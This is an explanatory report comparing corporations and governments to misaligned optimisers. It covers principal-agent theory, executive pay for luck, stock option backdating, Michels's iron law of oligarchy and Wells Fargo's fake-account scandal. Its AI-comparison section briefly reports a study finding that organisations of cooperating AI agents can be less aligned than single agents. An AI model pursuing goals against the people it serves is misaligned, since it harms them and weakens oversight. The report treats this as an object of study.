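# Corporations as misaligned optimisers: the record of firms and states that pursued the wrong goals

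## How an organisation can pursue the wrong goal

Companies, unions, public agencies and governments exist to serve particular groups, such as shareholders, members, patients and citizens, but their conduct often departs from that purpose. A chief executive may run the firm for his own comfort, a department may meet its target but spoil the product, or a well-run and profitable factory may pollute a river. Economists, lawyers and political scientists study much of this as the principal-agent problem, which can arise whenever one party acts on behalf of another. Researchers in artificial intelligence face a related problem in getting AI systems to do what people want, which they call alignment.

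Two terms from AI research are also useful for describing organisations. An optimiser is a system whose behaviour steers outcomes towards some goal, whether or not anyone chose that goal. A thermostat is one, and so is a houseplant that leans towards the window, although nobody chose the plant's goal. An optimiser is misaligned when it steers towards outcomes that the people it exists to serve would reject, as a navigation app does when it sends a driver over an expensive toll bridge to save one minute. Neither term implies a mind, so calling a company a misaligned optimiser describes the outcomes its behaviour steers towards, whatever the people inside it wanted.

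### Where the goal comes from

A company's charter and the law settle less about its goal than people often assume. Under section 172 of the United Kingdom's *Companies Act 2006*, a director must act in the way he or she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, who in most companies are the shareholders. The director must also "have regard" to employees, suppliers, customers, the community, the environment and the long term. The Act's official notes call this "enlightened shareholder value". The director must aim at the shareholders' benefit but need only consider the other interests, so one who carefully considers the harm to a river and goes ahead anyway may well have met the duty as written. The same section also lets a company adopt other purposes, and the director's duty is then to pursue those. In the United States, states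 authorise corporations to pursue any lawful purpose, according to the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). Neither text supports the common belief that the law requires every company to maximise profit.

Within these loose bounds, the owners' instructions matter more. One family tells its firm to stay small and keep its existing workers, while an investment fund wants fast growth and a sale in five years. A public agency has a statute instead of a charter, and a minister or legislature instead of shareholders.

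Pay rules influence even junior staff who know little about the organisation's formal purpose. A branch clerk who has never seen the charter knows exactly what the bonus is for. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) argues that pay also stops the people at the top from restraining the company as they should. Stock options give executives and board members "the same reward function as the machine they are asked to govern", where a reward function is the score that an AI system learns to raise. O'Reilly offers examples but no measurements. The mechanism is still easy to follow, because people whose job includes rejecting plans can make money by approving them.

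A goal can also arise without anyone setting it. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) starts from a problem with the textbook firm that maximises profit. A manager who does not know the future cannot choose the action that maximises profit, because each action has a spread of possible results and the spreads overlap. One project might promise 10 million on average but anything from a loss of 20 million to a gain of 40 million, and another 8 million almost for certain. A manager can prefer one spread to the other, but neither is the maximum.

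In Alchian's account, firms that realise positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasoning behind either result. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are on that road. An economist who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without knowing anyone's plans, though an onlooker might credit the travellers with foresight. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, even if every traveller had picked the same road as before.

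Alchian then allowed for the fact that real managers think. Unable to work out the best course, they experiment and copy firms that seem to succeed, which is how a customary mark-up or accounting ratio becomes orthodox practice. The result for a whole trade can still differ greatly from what anyone intended. In Alchian's example, wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers for its capital even if no firm responded to the wage rise.

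Alchian was writing about efficiency, but the mechanism he described can also favour conduct that people would not welcome. Suppose some dye works treat their waste and others dump it in the river, a few out of ignorance. Dumping is cheaper, so if the works are otherwise alike, those that dump will be over-represented among the survivors. Newcomers will copy the survivors, and dumping can spread without anyone ever weighing the harm to the river against the profit.

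The argument has limits. A firm needs only to make a profit against its actual rivals to pass the filter, so one with weak competitors can spend money inefficiently, or on treating its waste, for decades. A monopoly or a ministry barely faces the filter. How common a practice becomes also depends on how often organisations try it, not only on whether it is profitable. Profitability in turn depends on the rules in force, so a fine or a ban can change which practices survive.

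According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of the paper's origins, evolutionary economists see the paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists see it as a defence of profit maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014) accommodate both views in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*. They argue that firms do not and cannot operate as rational maximisers, but that markets retain the ones that fit, so economists may model firms as if they were maximising. This assumption does little harm in forecasting prices but is more likely to mislead in judging conduct, because a firm that looks single-minded about profit may be following habits that happened to be profitable.

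### Three gaps

To call an organisation's goal wrong, we have to say for whom it is wrong. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that, similarly, nobody can say whether an AI system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. For organisations, asking "for whom?" separates three gaps.

The leader–member gap separates the people who run an organisation from the people they run it for. In economics, an agent does a task on behalf of a principal. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) gives the examples of a mechanic working for a car owner and a chief executive working for shareholders. Hidden action is conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe directly, such as a mechanic billing for a new part but only cleaning the old one. Agency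 cost is what the principal loses because the agent's interests differ from their own, including the cost of monitoring. If the owner pays £200 for the part that was never fitted and £50 for a second garage to inspect the work, the agency cost is £250. The corporate equivalent might be a chief executive who spends profits on bonuses for senior managers when the shareholders expected dividends.

LaCroix explains that, in the idealised model, a principal who has all the agent's information can write a contract that makes serving her worthwhile, even when their goals differ. Diverging interests alone therefore do not make the agent act against her wishes. An agent who shares her incentives exactly can still do what she does not want if the two know different things, so a bad outcome is weak evidence of bad motives.

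The unit–whole gap is the gap between a part of an organisation, such as a branch or a sales team, and the whole organisation. Head office cannot watch every branch, so it rewards a proxy measure, which is something it can count, in place of the real goal. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls per hour, it gets short calls, some of which end before the customer's problem is solved. This may harm both leaders and members, even though the staff may not intend to harm either.

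The organisation–public gap opens when an organisation does what its leaders and members want but harms outsiders. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. For example, a bar's late music pleases the landlord and the drinkers but keeps the neighbours awake. Governments try to close this gap with penalties. The deterrent value of a penalty is the expected sanction, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty and discounted for delay, or *p* × *F* / (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *p* is the probability, *F* the penalty, *r* the yearly interest rate and *t* the delay in years. Suppose a driver who ignores a £5 parking meter runs a 1-in-20 risk of a £60 fine. The expected sanction is £3, so never paying the meter is cheaper over time. If the fine took ten years to arrive, the expected sanction would fall to about £1.50 at 7 per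 cent interest.

The body that imposes the penalties can also come to pursue the wrong goal. In regulatory capture, an industry's influence shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. For example, if taxi owners hold most of the seats on a town's taxi-licensing board, the board may turn down every new applicant. An industry may gain influence through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates, as when a council's food inspector takes a job with the restaurant chain she used to inspect.

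Narrowing one gap can widen another. Stock options are meant to narrow the leader–member gap by making executives richer when shareholders get richer. If O'Reilly is right, they also widen the organisation–public gap, because they reduce any reluctance a salaried manager might have felt about causing harm for profit. For a state, these two gaps partly overlap, since citizens are both its members and the public it acts on.

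### The comparison with AI

The comparison between companies and AI spread in December 2017. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's imaginary strawberry-picking AI, which covers the Earth in strawberry fields because it lacks the insight to question whether that is a good idea. Chiang argued that corporations are already machines of this kind. Later that month Charles Stross, also a science-fiction writer, told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". The published text of the talk, *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), argues that a company is artificial, has goals, replaces its people much as a body replaces cells, and must bring in revenue to survive, whatever it was founded to make. Stross likened companies to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that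 would turn all available metal into paperclips because it has no other aim. Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk in a post whose author already held the same view, and an opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams had drawn the parallel shortly before. Scholars have since made the comparison in more measured terms. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's remark that AI alignment is "quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance", and LaCroix treats alignment as a special case of a general problem among parties with different goals and information. These writers share the claim that people can set up a system that pursues a goal harder than they would wish and is then difficult to correct. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objected that the similarity is no reason to dismiss the danger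 from actual computers.

Organisations now also use AI, and this report distinguishes two kinds. An AI organisation consists of several AI agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. For example, one chatbot might split up a programming job while others write and check the code. This definition follows *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), whose title summarises its main result. An AI-driven organisation is a firm or agency in which AI systems make or carry out most decisions, with or without human staff. An online shop would qualify if software set the prices, ordered the stock and answered the customers, even if the owner still signed the tax return.

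### How to read the record

Much of what the public knows about organisations that went wrong comes from scandals, and scandals are a biased sample. O'Reilly and the Common Dreams piece both argue from lists of notorious harms by oil, drug and food companies. Such lists show that these things happen. They cannot show how often, because the number of exposed cases is a product of three things:

exposed cases = organisations × rate of misconduct × chance of exposure

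If 30 firms in a thousand are caught in scandals, it could be that 60 misbehaved and half were caught, or that 300 did and a tenth were caught. The misconduct rate would be 6 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, and we can't tell which is right from the 30 scandals alone, however much we know about them. This is why economists' attempts to estimate undetected fraud are useful.

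Alchian warns in his paper against drawing conclusions from survivors alone, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once the scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, purely by luck. A visitor who met only those pairs would look for a reason they had lasted. Alchian was thinking of long-lived firms, and he concluded that nobody can infer anything from them without knowing how many firms started. The same caution applies to conclusions drawn from books about corporate disasters.

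The bias affects which kinds of cases are exposed as well as how many. Shen and colleagues based ten of their test scenarios on large enforcement actions by United States federal agencies, and they caution that such actions reflect an agency's jurisdiction, resources and political conditions as well as the severity of the harm. A quick, visible injury with an identifiable victim is more likely to reach court than a slow one spread thinly over millions of people. So there is probably more misconduct than the exposed cases show, and the typical instance may be less severe.

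Court documents can establish what insiders knew and when, as they did for the chemical company DuPont, because each side in a lawsuit can force the other to hand over internal papers. These papers are often the only way to tell a cover-up from an honest mistake. However, they are evidence about only one organisation, they have been sifted by lawyers trying to win a case, and comparable firms that behaved well leave no such archive.

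Finding rates and causes requires other methods. A tax office that audits randomly chosen returns can estimate how many are false, including those nobody would have suspected. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which organisations get, say, a new kind of inspection, so any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the inspection. In a natural experiment, researchers use a difference they didn't assign. For example, if one state raises its penalties and its neighbour does not, they can compare outcomes in the two states. This evidence is weaker because the states may differ in other ways. Both methods suit modest, repeatable questions. Researchers can't randomly assign a famine or a twenty-year cover-up, so they have to rely on documents and historians to study those.

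The claim that organisations are misaligned also has to be capable of failing. Several findings would count against it:

- Random audits might show that misconduct is rare, and no more common in organisations than among similar people working on their own account. The scandals would then be the coin-tossers of the sample.
- Errors might scatter. Ignorance and bad luck should hurt the people making the decisions about as often as they help them, whereas a misaligned organisation should err mostly in the direction of the bonus, the target or the profit. If a company's safety estimates turned out too gloomy as often as too rosy, plain error would be the better explanation.
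- Conduct might stay put when rewards and penalties change. The harm could still be real, but the mechanisms of pay, proxy measures and expected sanctions would be the wrong account of it.
- The people affected might accept the bargain if they knew its full cost. Every factory makes some noise, and many towns want the factory. Misalignment requires an outcome that people would reject, so a list of harms is not enough to establish it.

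## Leaders who serve themselves rather than their members

Adam Smith described the gap between leaders and members almost two centuries before economists modelled it. In *The Wealth of Nations* he wrote that company directors are "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own", so nobody should expect them to watch it as closely as partners watch theirs. The passage comes from a history of Britain's trading companies that Smith promised his publisher in 1782, as Standard Ebooks' *Editor's Introduction* records, and added to the third edition. He was criticising chartered companies such as the East India Company, and *On Smith's Approach to Corporate Governance* (2009) warns against applying his remarks to corporations in general. Smith thought joint-stock companies could do well in banking, insurance, canals and water supply, where the work was routine.

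By the twentieth century, it was normal for managers to run large companies that other people owned. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, classified the 200 largest American non-financial companies by who controlled them. It classed 44 per cent of the companies, with 58 per cent of the combined wealth, as controlled by managers, because no shareholder held enough stock to overrule them. Berle and Means called this the separation of ownership from control. Small shareholders have little reason to challenge the managers. Someone who owns one ten-thousandth of a company and spends £1,000 uncovering £1 million of waste gets back only £100.

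### The price of a perk

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) calculates what a manager pays for comforts he buys with the firm's money. If he owns the whole firm, he bears the full cost. If he sells part of it and keeps a fraction α, each £1 the firm spends on his comfort costs him only α × £1.

Suppose the founder and sole owner of a firm would like a £100,000 refit of his office. The refit would earn the firm nothing, and he values it at £30,000, so he turns it down. If he sells 80 per cent of the shares, the refit costs him only £20,000, so he goes ahead.

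Buyers who expect this value the firm at £9.9 million and offer £7.92 million for their 80 per cent instead of £8 million. The founder's remaining shares are worth £1.98 million, so his total wealth is £9.9 million and he bears the whole £100,000 loss. He values the office at £30,000, which leaves him £70,000 worse off than if he could have convinced the buyers that he would forgo it. He would therefore pay up to £70,000 for an audit or a contract term that convinced them. Jensen and Meckling call this a bonding cost and count it as part of the agency cost.

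The founder bears the cost of his perks only because buyers foresee them and pay less for the shares. A chief executive hired later did not sell them their shares, and if he turns out greedier than they expected, they bear most of the cost. He also usually owns very little of the company. In a sample of large American companies that Bertrand and Mullainathan cite, 90 per cent of chief executives held less than 5 per cent of the stock. Jensen and Meckling expected managers to do more damage by avoiding promising new ventures that seemed like too much trouble than by taking perks.

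### How much of the profit to pay

If a small stake gives a manager weak incentives, shareholders can pay him a share of the profit. The standard model for setting that share has one manager with one task. The profit is *x* = *e* + *ε*, where *e* is what the manager's effort adds and *ε* is luck, which averages zero and has variance *σ*², a measure of how widely it swings. The manager's pay is *s* + *bx*, where *s* is a fixed salary and *b* is his share of the profit. He finds effort as unpleasant as losing *ce*²/2 in pay, where a larger *c* means that extra effort becomes unpleasant faster. His risk aversion, *k*, is how strongly he dislikes uncertain pay.

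- The manager adds effort until the next unit costs him as much as it earns him. That happens where *ce* = *b*, so *e* = *b*/*c*.
- Uncertain pay is worth less to him than the same average sum for certain. The difference is *kb*²*σ*²/2, and shareholders have to make it up in salary or he will work elsewhere.
- The best share maximises what effort adds minus both costs, *e* − *ce*²/2 − *kb*²*σ*²/2. Putting in *e* = *b*/*c* and solving gives *b*\* = 1 / (1 + *kcσ*²).

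The best share therefore falls as risk aversion, noise or the cost of effort rises. If *kcσ*² is 1, the manager should get half the profit. If the swings in profit due to luck then double in size, *σ*² quadruples and his share drops to a fifth. A manager who does not mind risk (*k* = 0) should get all the profit, in effect buying it from the firm for a fixed fee. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out in 1987 the conditions under which a straight-line contract like this is best. The advice changes when the manager has several tasks, because a strong bonus can pull effort away from the ones nobody measures.

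The model also predicts that a chief executive's pay should not depend on luck that shareholders can see, such as the price of crude for an oil company. The board knows that price and can subtract its effect on profit before working out the bonus, which removes some of the risk and leaves the reward for effort unchanged.

### Pay for luck

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested that prediction on the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. They estimated how much of each firm's performance the oil price alone could predict, then measured how pay responded to the predicted part. Pay rose by about 0.38 per cent when shareholder wealth rose by 1 per cent for any reason, and by 0.35 per cent when the oil price caused the same rise. Average pay and the oil price moved in the same direction in twelve of seventeen years, and in the other five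 pay rose while the price fell.

They found much the same among 792 large companies in many industries, measuring luck by exchange rates and industry-wide profits. Boards could have adjusted pay to exclude luck, but they didn't. Salaries and bonuses followed luck as closely as total pay did, so fixed schedules of share options can't be the whole explanation.

Pay for luck could have an innocent explanation. When oil booms, a good oil executive may be worth more to rival firms, and the board may have to match their offers. Bertrand and Mullainathan preferred an explanation they call skimming, in which the chief executive has gained control of his own pay and takes more in good years because shareholders are less likely to notice. Skimming should be rarer where shareholders watch more closely, and they found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33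 per cent, while ordinary pay for performance hardly changed. This evidence is suggestive, because companies don't acquire such shareholders at random. *Are Energy Executives Rewarded for Luck?* later found a similar oil-price effect, larger at companies with more insiders on the board, but it also allows for explanations in which firms are serving their shareholders.

The evidence on share options is harder to explain innocently. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If the shares cost £50 today and cost £40 three weeks ago, writing the earlier date on the grant gives the executive an immediate gain of £10 per option.

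David Yermack found in 1997 that share prices beat expectations by over 2 per cent in the 50 trading days after 620 stock option grants to chief executives, and concluded that executives arranged to receive options just before good news. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, found that returns were also unusually low before unscheduled grants. Part of the dip and recovery came from movements in the whole market, which executives had no special ability to forecast. The simplest explanation was that some executives had chosen the grant date afterwards.

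From August 2002, American companies had to report executive stock option grants within two business days, which left little time to backdate them to a day with a lower share price. Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option Grants?*, found that the stock price pattern around grants became much weaker after the change, and disappeared for grants that companies reported within a day. In 2009 they estimated that 13.6 per cent of grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005 were backdated or otherwise manipulated.

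### The quiet life

Executives can also serve themselves by avoiding hard decisions. The threat of a hostile takeover should discourage this, because the buyer acquires the company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states weakened the threat with laws that made a hostile buyer wait years before merging with the company or selling its assets.

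Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws as a natural experiment. Each law covers companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are. So when Delaware passed its law in 1988, they could compare two New York factories, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and the other by a company incorporated in California. Both faced the same local economy, but only the first had newly protected managers. The data covered 224,188 plant-years (one plant-year is one factory in one year).

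Production workers' wages rose by about 1 per cent in protected firms and white-collar wages by about 4 per cent. The yearly chance that a firm would close or sell a plant fell by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9 per cent, and the chance that it would open or buy one fell by a similar amount. Firms did not grow, which counts against the older theory that unsupervised managers build empires. Productivity and the return on capital both fell. The workers gained from the higher wages, but the managers had apparently spent shareholders' money to make their own jobs easier.

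The finding is less secure than it once looked. Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, re-examined research of this type with newer methods and found little evidence that the laws reliably changed what firms did. One problem is that states passed their laws in different years, so the usual method compares firms just getting a law with a group that includes firms that already have one. If a law's effect builds up over time, this distorts the comparison. Another problem is that courts had already approved the "poison pill", which lets a board make a takeover ruinously expensive by issuing cheap shares to everyone except the bidder. A board can adopt one whenever a bidder appears, so the laws may have added little. Baker's earlier draft, *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* (2023), reports that Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry accept much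 of this criticism but still think the laws gave managers some extra protection. The quiet life remains a plausible account of what sheltered managers want, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on luck and backdating.

### What markets can explain

Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers discipline themselves for the sake of their careers, because anyone who wastes shareholders' money this year will get worse job offers next year. This works only if outsiders can see the waste, and only for managers who still need another job. Takeovers provide a second check, although Karpoff and Wittry, in *Corporate takeover defenses*, find that over 99 per cent of mature firms have at least one of six common defences against them.

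Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier (2008) explained high executive pay by the size of firms. In their model, the largest firms compete for the best managers, because small differences in talent are worth a lot to a huge company. They estimated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016 per cent, but for a $100 billion company that is $16 million. American chief executives' pay rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did the value of large companies. The model fits earlier decades less well. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that from the 1940s to the 1970s companies grew a great deal while executive pay barely moved.

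The size theory can account for some pay for luck, since a boom makes every firm in the industry bigger. It does not explain as well why pay for luck falls when a large shareholder joins the board. It also gives no reason for anyone to falsify the grant date of stock options, since executives would already be receiving a competitive wage.

In 2018 Tesla's board granted Elon Musk options over about 304 million shares if the company hit a series of milestones, and it hit them. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued. In 2024 the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick cancelled the award after finding that the directors had conflicts of interest and that shareholders had voted without key facts, according to Dawn's *US court restores Elon Musk's Tesla pay package*. The Delaware Supreme Court restored it in December 2025, when it was worth about $139 billion, because cancelling it left Musk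 unpaid for six years of work. The court did not clear the board's conduct, and it pointed to serious faults in the process, including Musk's control over the timing of his own award, according to Mondaq's *Delaware State Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk $56 Billion Compensation Package*.

Firm size alone does not explain the size of Musk's award. Tesla was worth about $59 billion when the board made the grant, and 0.016 per cent of that is under $10 million. The options were worth about $2.6 billion at the time, before anyone knew the milestones would be met. Musk's defenders can point out that shareholders became far richer, and argue that he is no ordinary executive. But he already owned about 22 per cent of the company, so he stood to gain about $22 from every $100 of growth in its value without the award. McCormick observed that the board never asked whether it needed the award to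 keep him.

In November 2025 about 75 per cent of Tesla's voting shares backed a new award for Elon Musk worth up to roughly $1 trillion. Its conditions combine profit and product targets with market-value targets that rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion (Jacobs, 2025, *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk*). The market-value targets are not adjusted for luck. Tesla was worth $1.54 trillion at the time, so it would meet the first one if share prices in general rose by 30 per cent. Still, these shareholders voted after years of public litigation over the earlier award, and it is hard to call an outcome misaligned when well-informed members choose it.

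But it has become harder for shareholders to object later. Tesla has moved its legal home to Texas, where its bylaws now require a shareholder to own 3 per cent of the company before bringing a suit like Tornetta's. In September 2026 the federal securities regulator cleared a programme that automatically votes small investors' shares with the board (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*).

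### Parties and unions

Members of a political party or trade union usually have one vote each, but no share price to signal trouble and no outside bidder to remove bad leaders. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that a few people end up controlling such organisations. He drew heavily on Germany's Social Democratic Party, a demanding test because the party was committed to equality.

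In Michels's account, officials can take over a party without anyone planning it. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything in meetings, so it appoints officials. The officials learn the rules, run the newspaper and control the money, until ordinary members lack the knowledge to challenge them. Most members don't attend meetings and are glad that someone else does. The officials, some of them former manual workers, come to depend on their salaries and grow wary of anything that might endanger the organisation, including the radical policies it was founded to pursue. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. He relied on observation, much of it from his own time in the party, and did not count how many organisations avoided this outcome.

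*Union Democracy* (1956), by the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, is about the International Typographical Union, which represented North American printers. Two organised parties had competed for its national offices for decades, and sitting presidents regularly lost. The sociologists studied the union's history and interviewed members in New York to find out why.

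Part of the answer was the printers' social life. Many worked nights and spent their free time with other printers, in clubs and sports leagues that the leadership did not run, so members could learn about union politics and organise without its help. Printers also earned nearly as much as their officers, so a president who lost an election could return to the print shop without a great fall in income. In many other unions, defeat meant returning to much harder and worse-paid work, which gave leaders a strong reason to hold on to office. The rival party also monitored the leaders, which individual members had no reason to do themselves, because exposing the leaders' mistakes was its best way of winning the next election. Lipset and his colleagues did not expect many unions to share these conditions. The printers showed that the iron law has exceptions, but Michels may still have been right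 about most large organisations.

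## Targets that displace the purpose they measure

The bonus formula in the previous section assumes a manager with one task. Most jobs have several, and the employer can usually measure performance on only some of them. A hospital can count the patients a nurse sees in a shift, but it can't measure how carefully she listens to them. Holmström and Milgrom extended their model to such jobs in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

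### Two tasks and one bonus

Suppose a bank clerk opens new accounts and solves existing customers' problems, but the bank counts only the accounts. Each day he opens *e*₁ accounts and solves *e*₂ problems. He gets satisfaction worth *a* from each, so he does some of both even on a flat salary. The bank then adds a bonus of *b* per account. The burden of his effort, in money terms, is (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2 + *γe*₁*e*₂, where *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much work on one task makes the other more tiring.

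- He does each task until the next unit costs him as much as it brings him. For accounts, that means *e*₁ + *γe*₂ = *a* + *b*. For problems, it means *e*₂ + *γe*₁ = *a*.
- The second equation gives *e*₂ = *a* − *γe*₁, so each extra account displaces *γ* of a solved problem.
- If an account is worth *p*₁ to the bank and a solved problem *p*₂, each extra account changes the total by *p*₁ − *γp*₂. The bonus lowers total value whenever *γp*₂ is larger than *p*₁.

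Let *a* be £9 and *γ* be a half. An account is worth £20 to the bank, and a solved problem is worth £60 because the customer stays.

| Bonus per account | Accounts opened | Problems solved | Daily value before bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | £480 |
| £3 | 10 | 4 | £440 |
| £6 | 14 | 2 | £400 |
| £9 | 18 | 0 | £360 |

At the highest bonus, the number of new accounts triples, but the clerk's work is worth a quarter less and the bank owes him £162 a day in bonuses.

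The best bonus in this version of the model is *b*\* = (*p*₁ − *γp*₂) / (1 + *kσ*²(1 − *γ*²)), where *k* is again the clerk's risk aversion and *σ*² the noise in the measure. In the example the numerator is negative, so the bank should pay no bonus. If a solved problem were worth only £30, the best bonus for a clerk who did not mind risk would be £5, compared with £20 if opening accounts displaced nothing. The £15 difference comes entirely from the displaced problem-solving, which nobody counts.

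Holmström and Milgrom offered this as a reason so many employers pay flat salaries. They also pointed out that an employer can divide the work differently. The bank could pay one clerk a bonus to open accounts and another a salary to solve problems, and the bonus would then no longer draw effort away from solving problems.

The clerk in the model is honest, but a real clerk can also invent accounts, which takes less effort than finding willing customers and earns the same bonus.

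The general idea is older than the model. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), including universities that hope for good teaching but promote people for research. In the same year Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control, which can happen without any cheating. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in a later wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. That wording is too strong as a universal rule, as English hospital waiting times show.

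### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, judged its branch staff largely by how many products they sold. The bank's independent directors described the consequences in its *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which their lawyers interviewed 100 people. The directors had a reason to blame the managers below them, since the scandal happened on their watch. However, the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted as part of a settlement in 2020, supports the report's main points.

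The bank's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It told investors that cross-selling was the cornerstone of its business, and from at least 2000 it published the average number of products per household. This average was a reasonable proxy for customer satisfaction at first, because someone who chooses to keep a mortgage, a savings account and a credit card at one bank is probably satisfied with it.

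Carrie Tolstedt ran Wells Fargo's branches from 2002, and her planning chief, Matthew Raphaelson, was responsible for their sales goals. The goals rose nearly every year until 2013. Managers called them "50/50 plans", because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The division passed the goals down to regions and then to branches, and daily reports ranked managers against each other. Every January the daily targets went up for a sales campaign. In Los Angeles, managers had to run between two lines of colleagues in fancy dress and report their sales at a whiteboard.

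The bonuses were small. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, or roughly $4 per working day. But after 2010, low sales could also lead to a bad performance review, and many staff believed they would lose their jobs. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of staff who had left after misconduct investigations, and found frequent mentions of pressure to sell but infrequent mentions of bonuses. People caught cheating may prefer to blame pressure rather than greed, but the bank's own investigators had also concluded in 2004 that fear of dismissal was the motive. The *b* in the model should therefore cover everything that depends on the count, including the banker's job.

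Staff opened accounts without asking customers, forged signatures and made up PINs to activate debit cards. Some signed up their relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

The bank added measures of quality, and staff faked those too. A banker got credit for a new account only if the customer put money in it, so some bankers secretly moved money from the customer's existing account. The bank called this simulated funding. It also surveyed customers by telephone, and staff entered false phone numbers so that the survey would not reach unhappy customers. A minimum standard could also become a target. The head of the Arizona branches told a manager to stay above the required 87.5 per cent of accounts funded, and warned her that she would lose sales by aiming for 100.

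The fake and unwanted accounts made the next year's goals harder to meet, because the division counted them as sales and set each year's goal by adding growth to the previous year's total.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) reports the bank's own estimate that, between May 2011 and July 2015, staff opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised, about 2.1 million in total. Some of these were probably authorised, but the estimate covers only four years of a practice that lasted from at least 2002 to 2016.

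The suspect accounts earned the bank very little, with customers incurring about $2.4 million in fees on them. When the directors' consultants recalculated the published ratio without suspect or unfunded accounts, it fell by at most 0.04 from about 6. Even that could affect what the bank told investors, since the ratio grew by only 0.11 in all of 2013. Unused products of all kinds inflated the ratio more. The Department of Justice found that the division's leaders knew up to a tenth of the products in the ratio had gone unused for a year. They developed a second ratio without these products but never published it, partly because they feared investors would ask about past sales practices.

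The timing suggests that the targets caused much of the misconduct. As the goals became harder to meet, the share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. It rose after the bank began to ease the goals, and passed 95 per cent by 2016. The bank was also monitoring staff more closely by then, so easier goals may not fully explain the rise. The January campaign gives better evidence, because the targets were higher than in the months around it while the staff and branches were much the same. In every year from 2008, customers funded a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than in an average month.

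### What Wells Fargo's board did not know

In 2004 Tolstedt wrote to John Stumpf, the future chief executive, that a bank which rewards staff for daily sales alone is "asking for trouble". In August of that year, an internal investigator reported that staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals. After two other banks changed their sales incentives, they dismissed far fewer people for this kind of cheating. The directors found no evidence that the recommendation reached anyone more senior than its first recipients, who included the chief auditor.

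The bank responded by dismissing people, about 1 per cent of the division's staff each year by 2013. That figure included only the people the bank had caught, but Stumpf took it to mean that the other 99 per cent were behaving properly.

No report to the board listed sales practices as a significant risk until 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had exposed the cheating in late 2013. Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, and the board's risk committee then asked how many people the bank had dismissed for cheating. A draft of the answer included the 1 per cent figure, but participants in a call between Tolstedt's division and the bank's lawyers deleted the figure. None of those interviewed later could remember why. According to Wells Fargo's directors, it was most likely because Tolstedt and her risk officer called the figure unreliable, although the head of investigations had defended it.

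The committee heard about only 230 dismissals, all from a single investigation that had started in Southern California, out of 2,522 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 2014. The board learned only from the legal settlements of September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011, almost all of them branch employees. The directors criticised themselves for accepting vague assurances.

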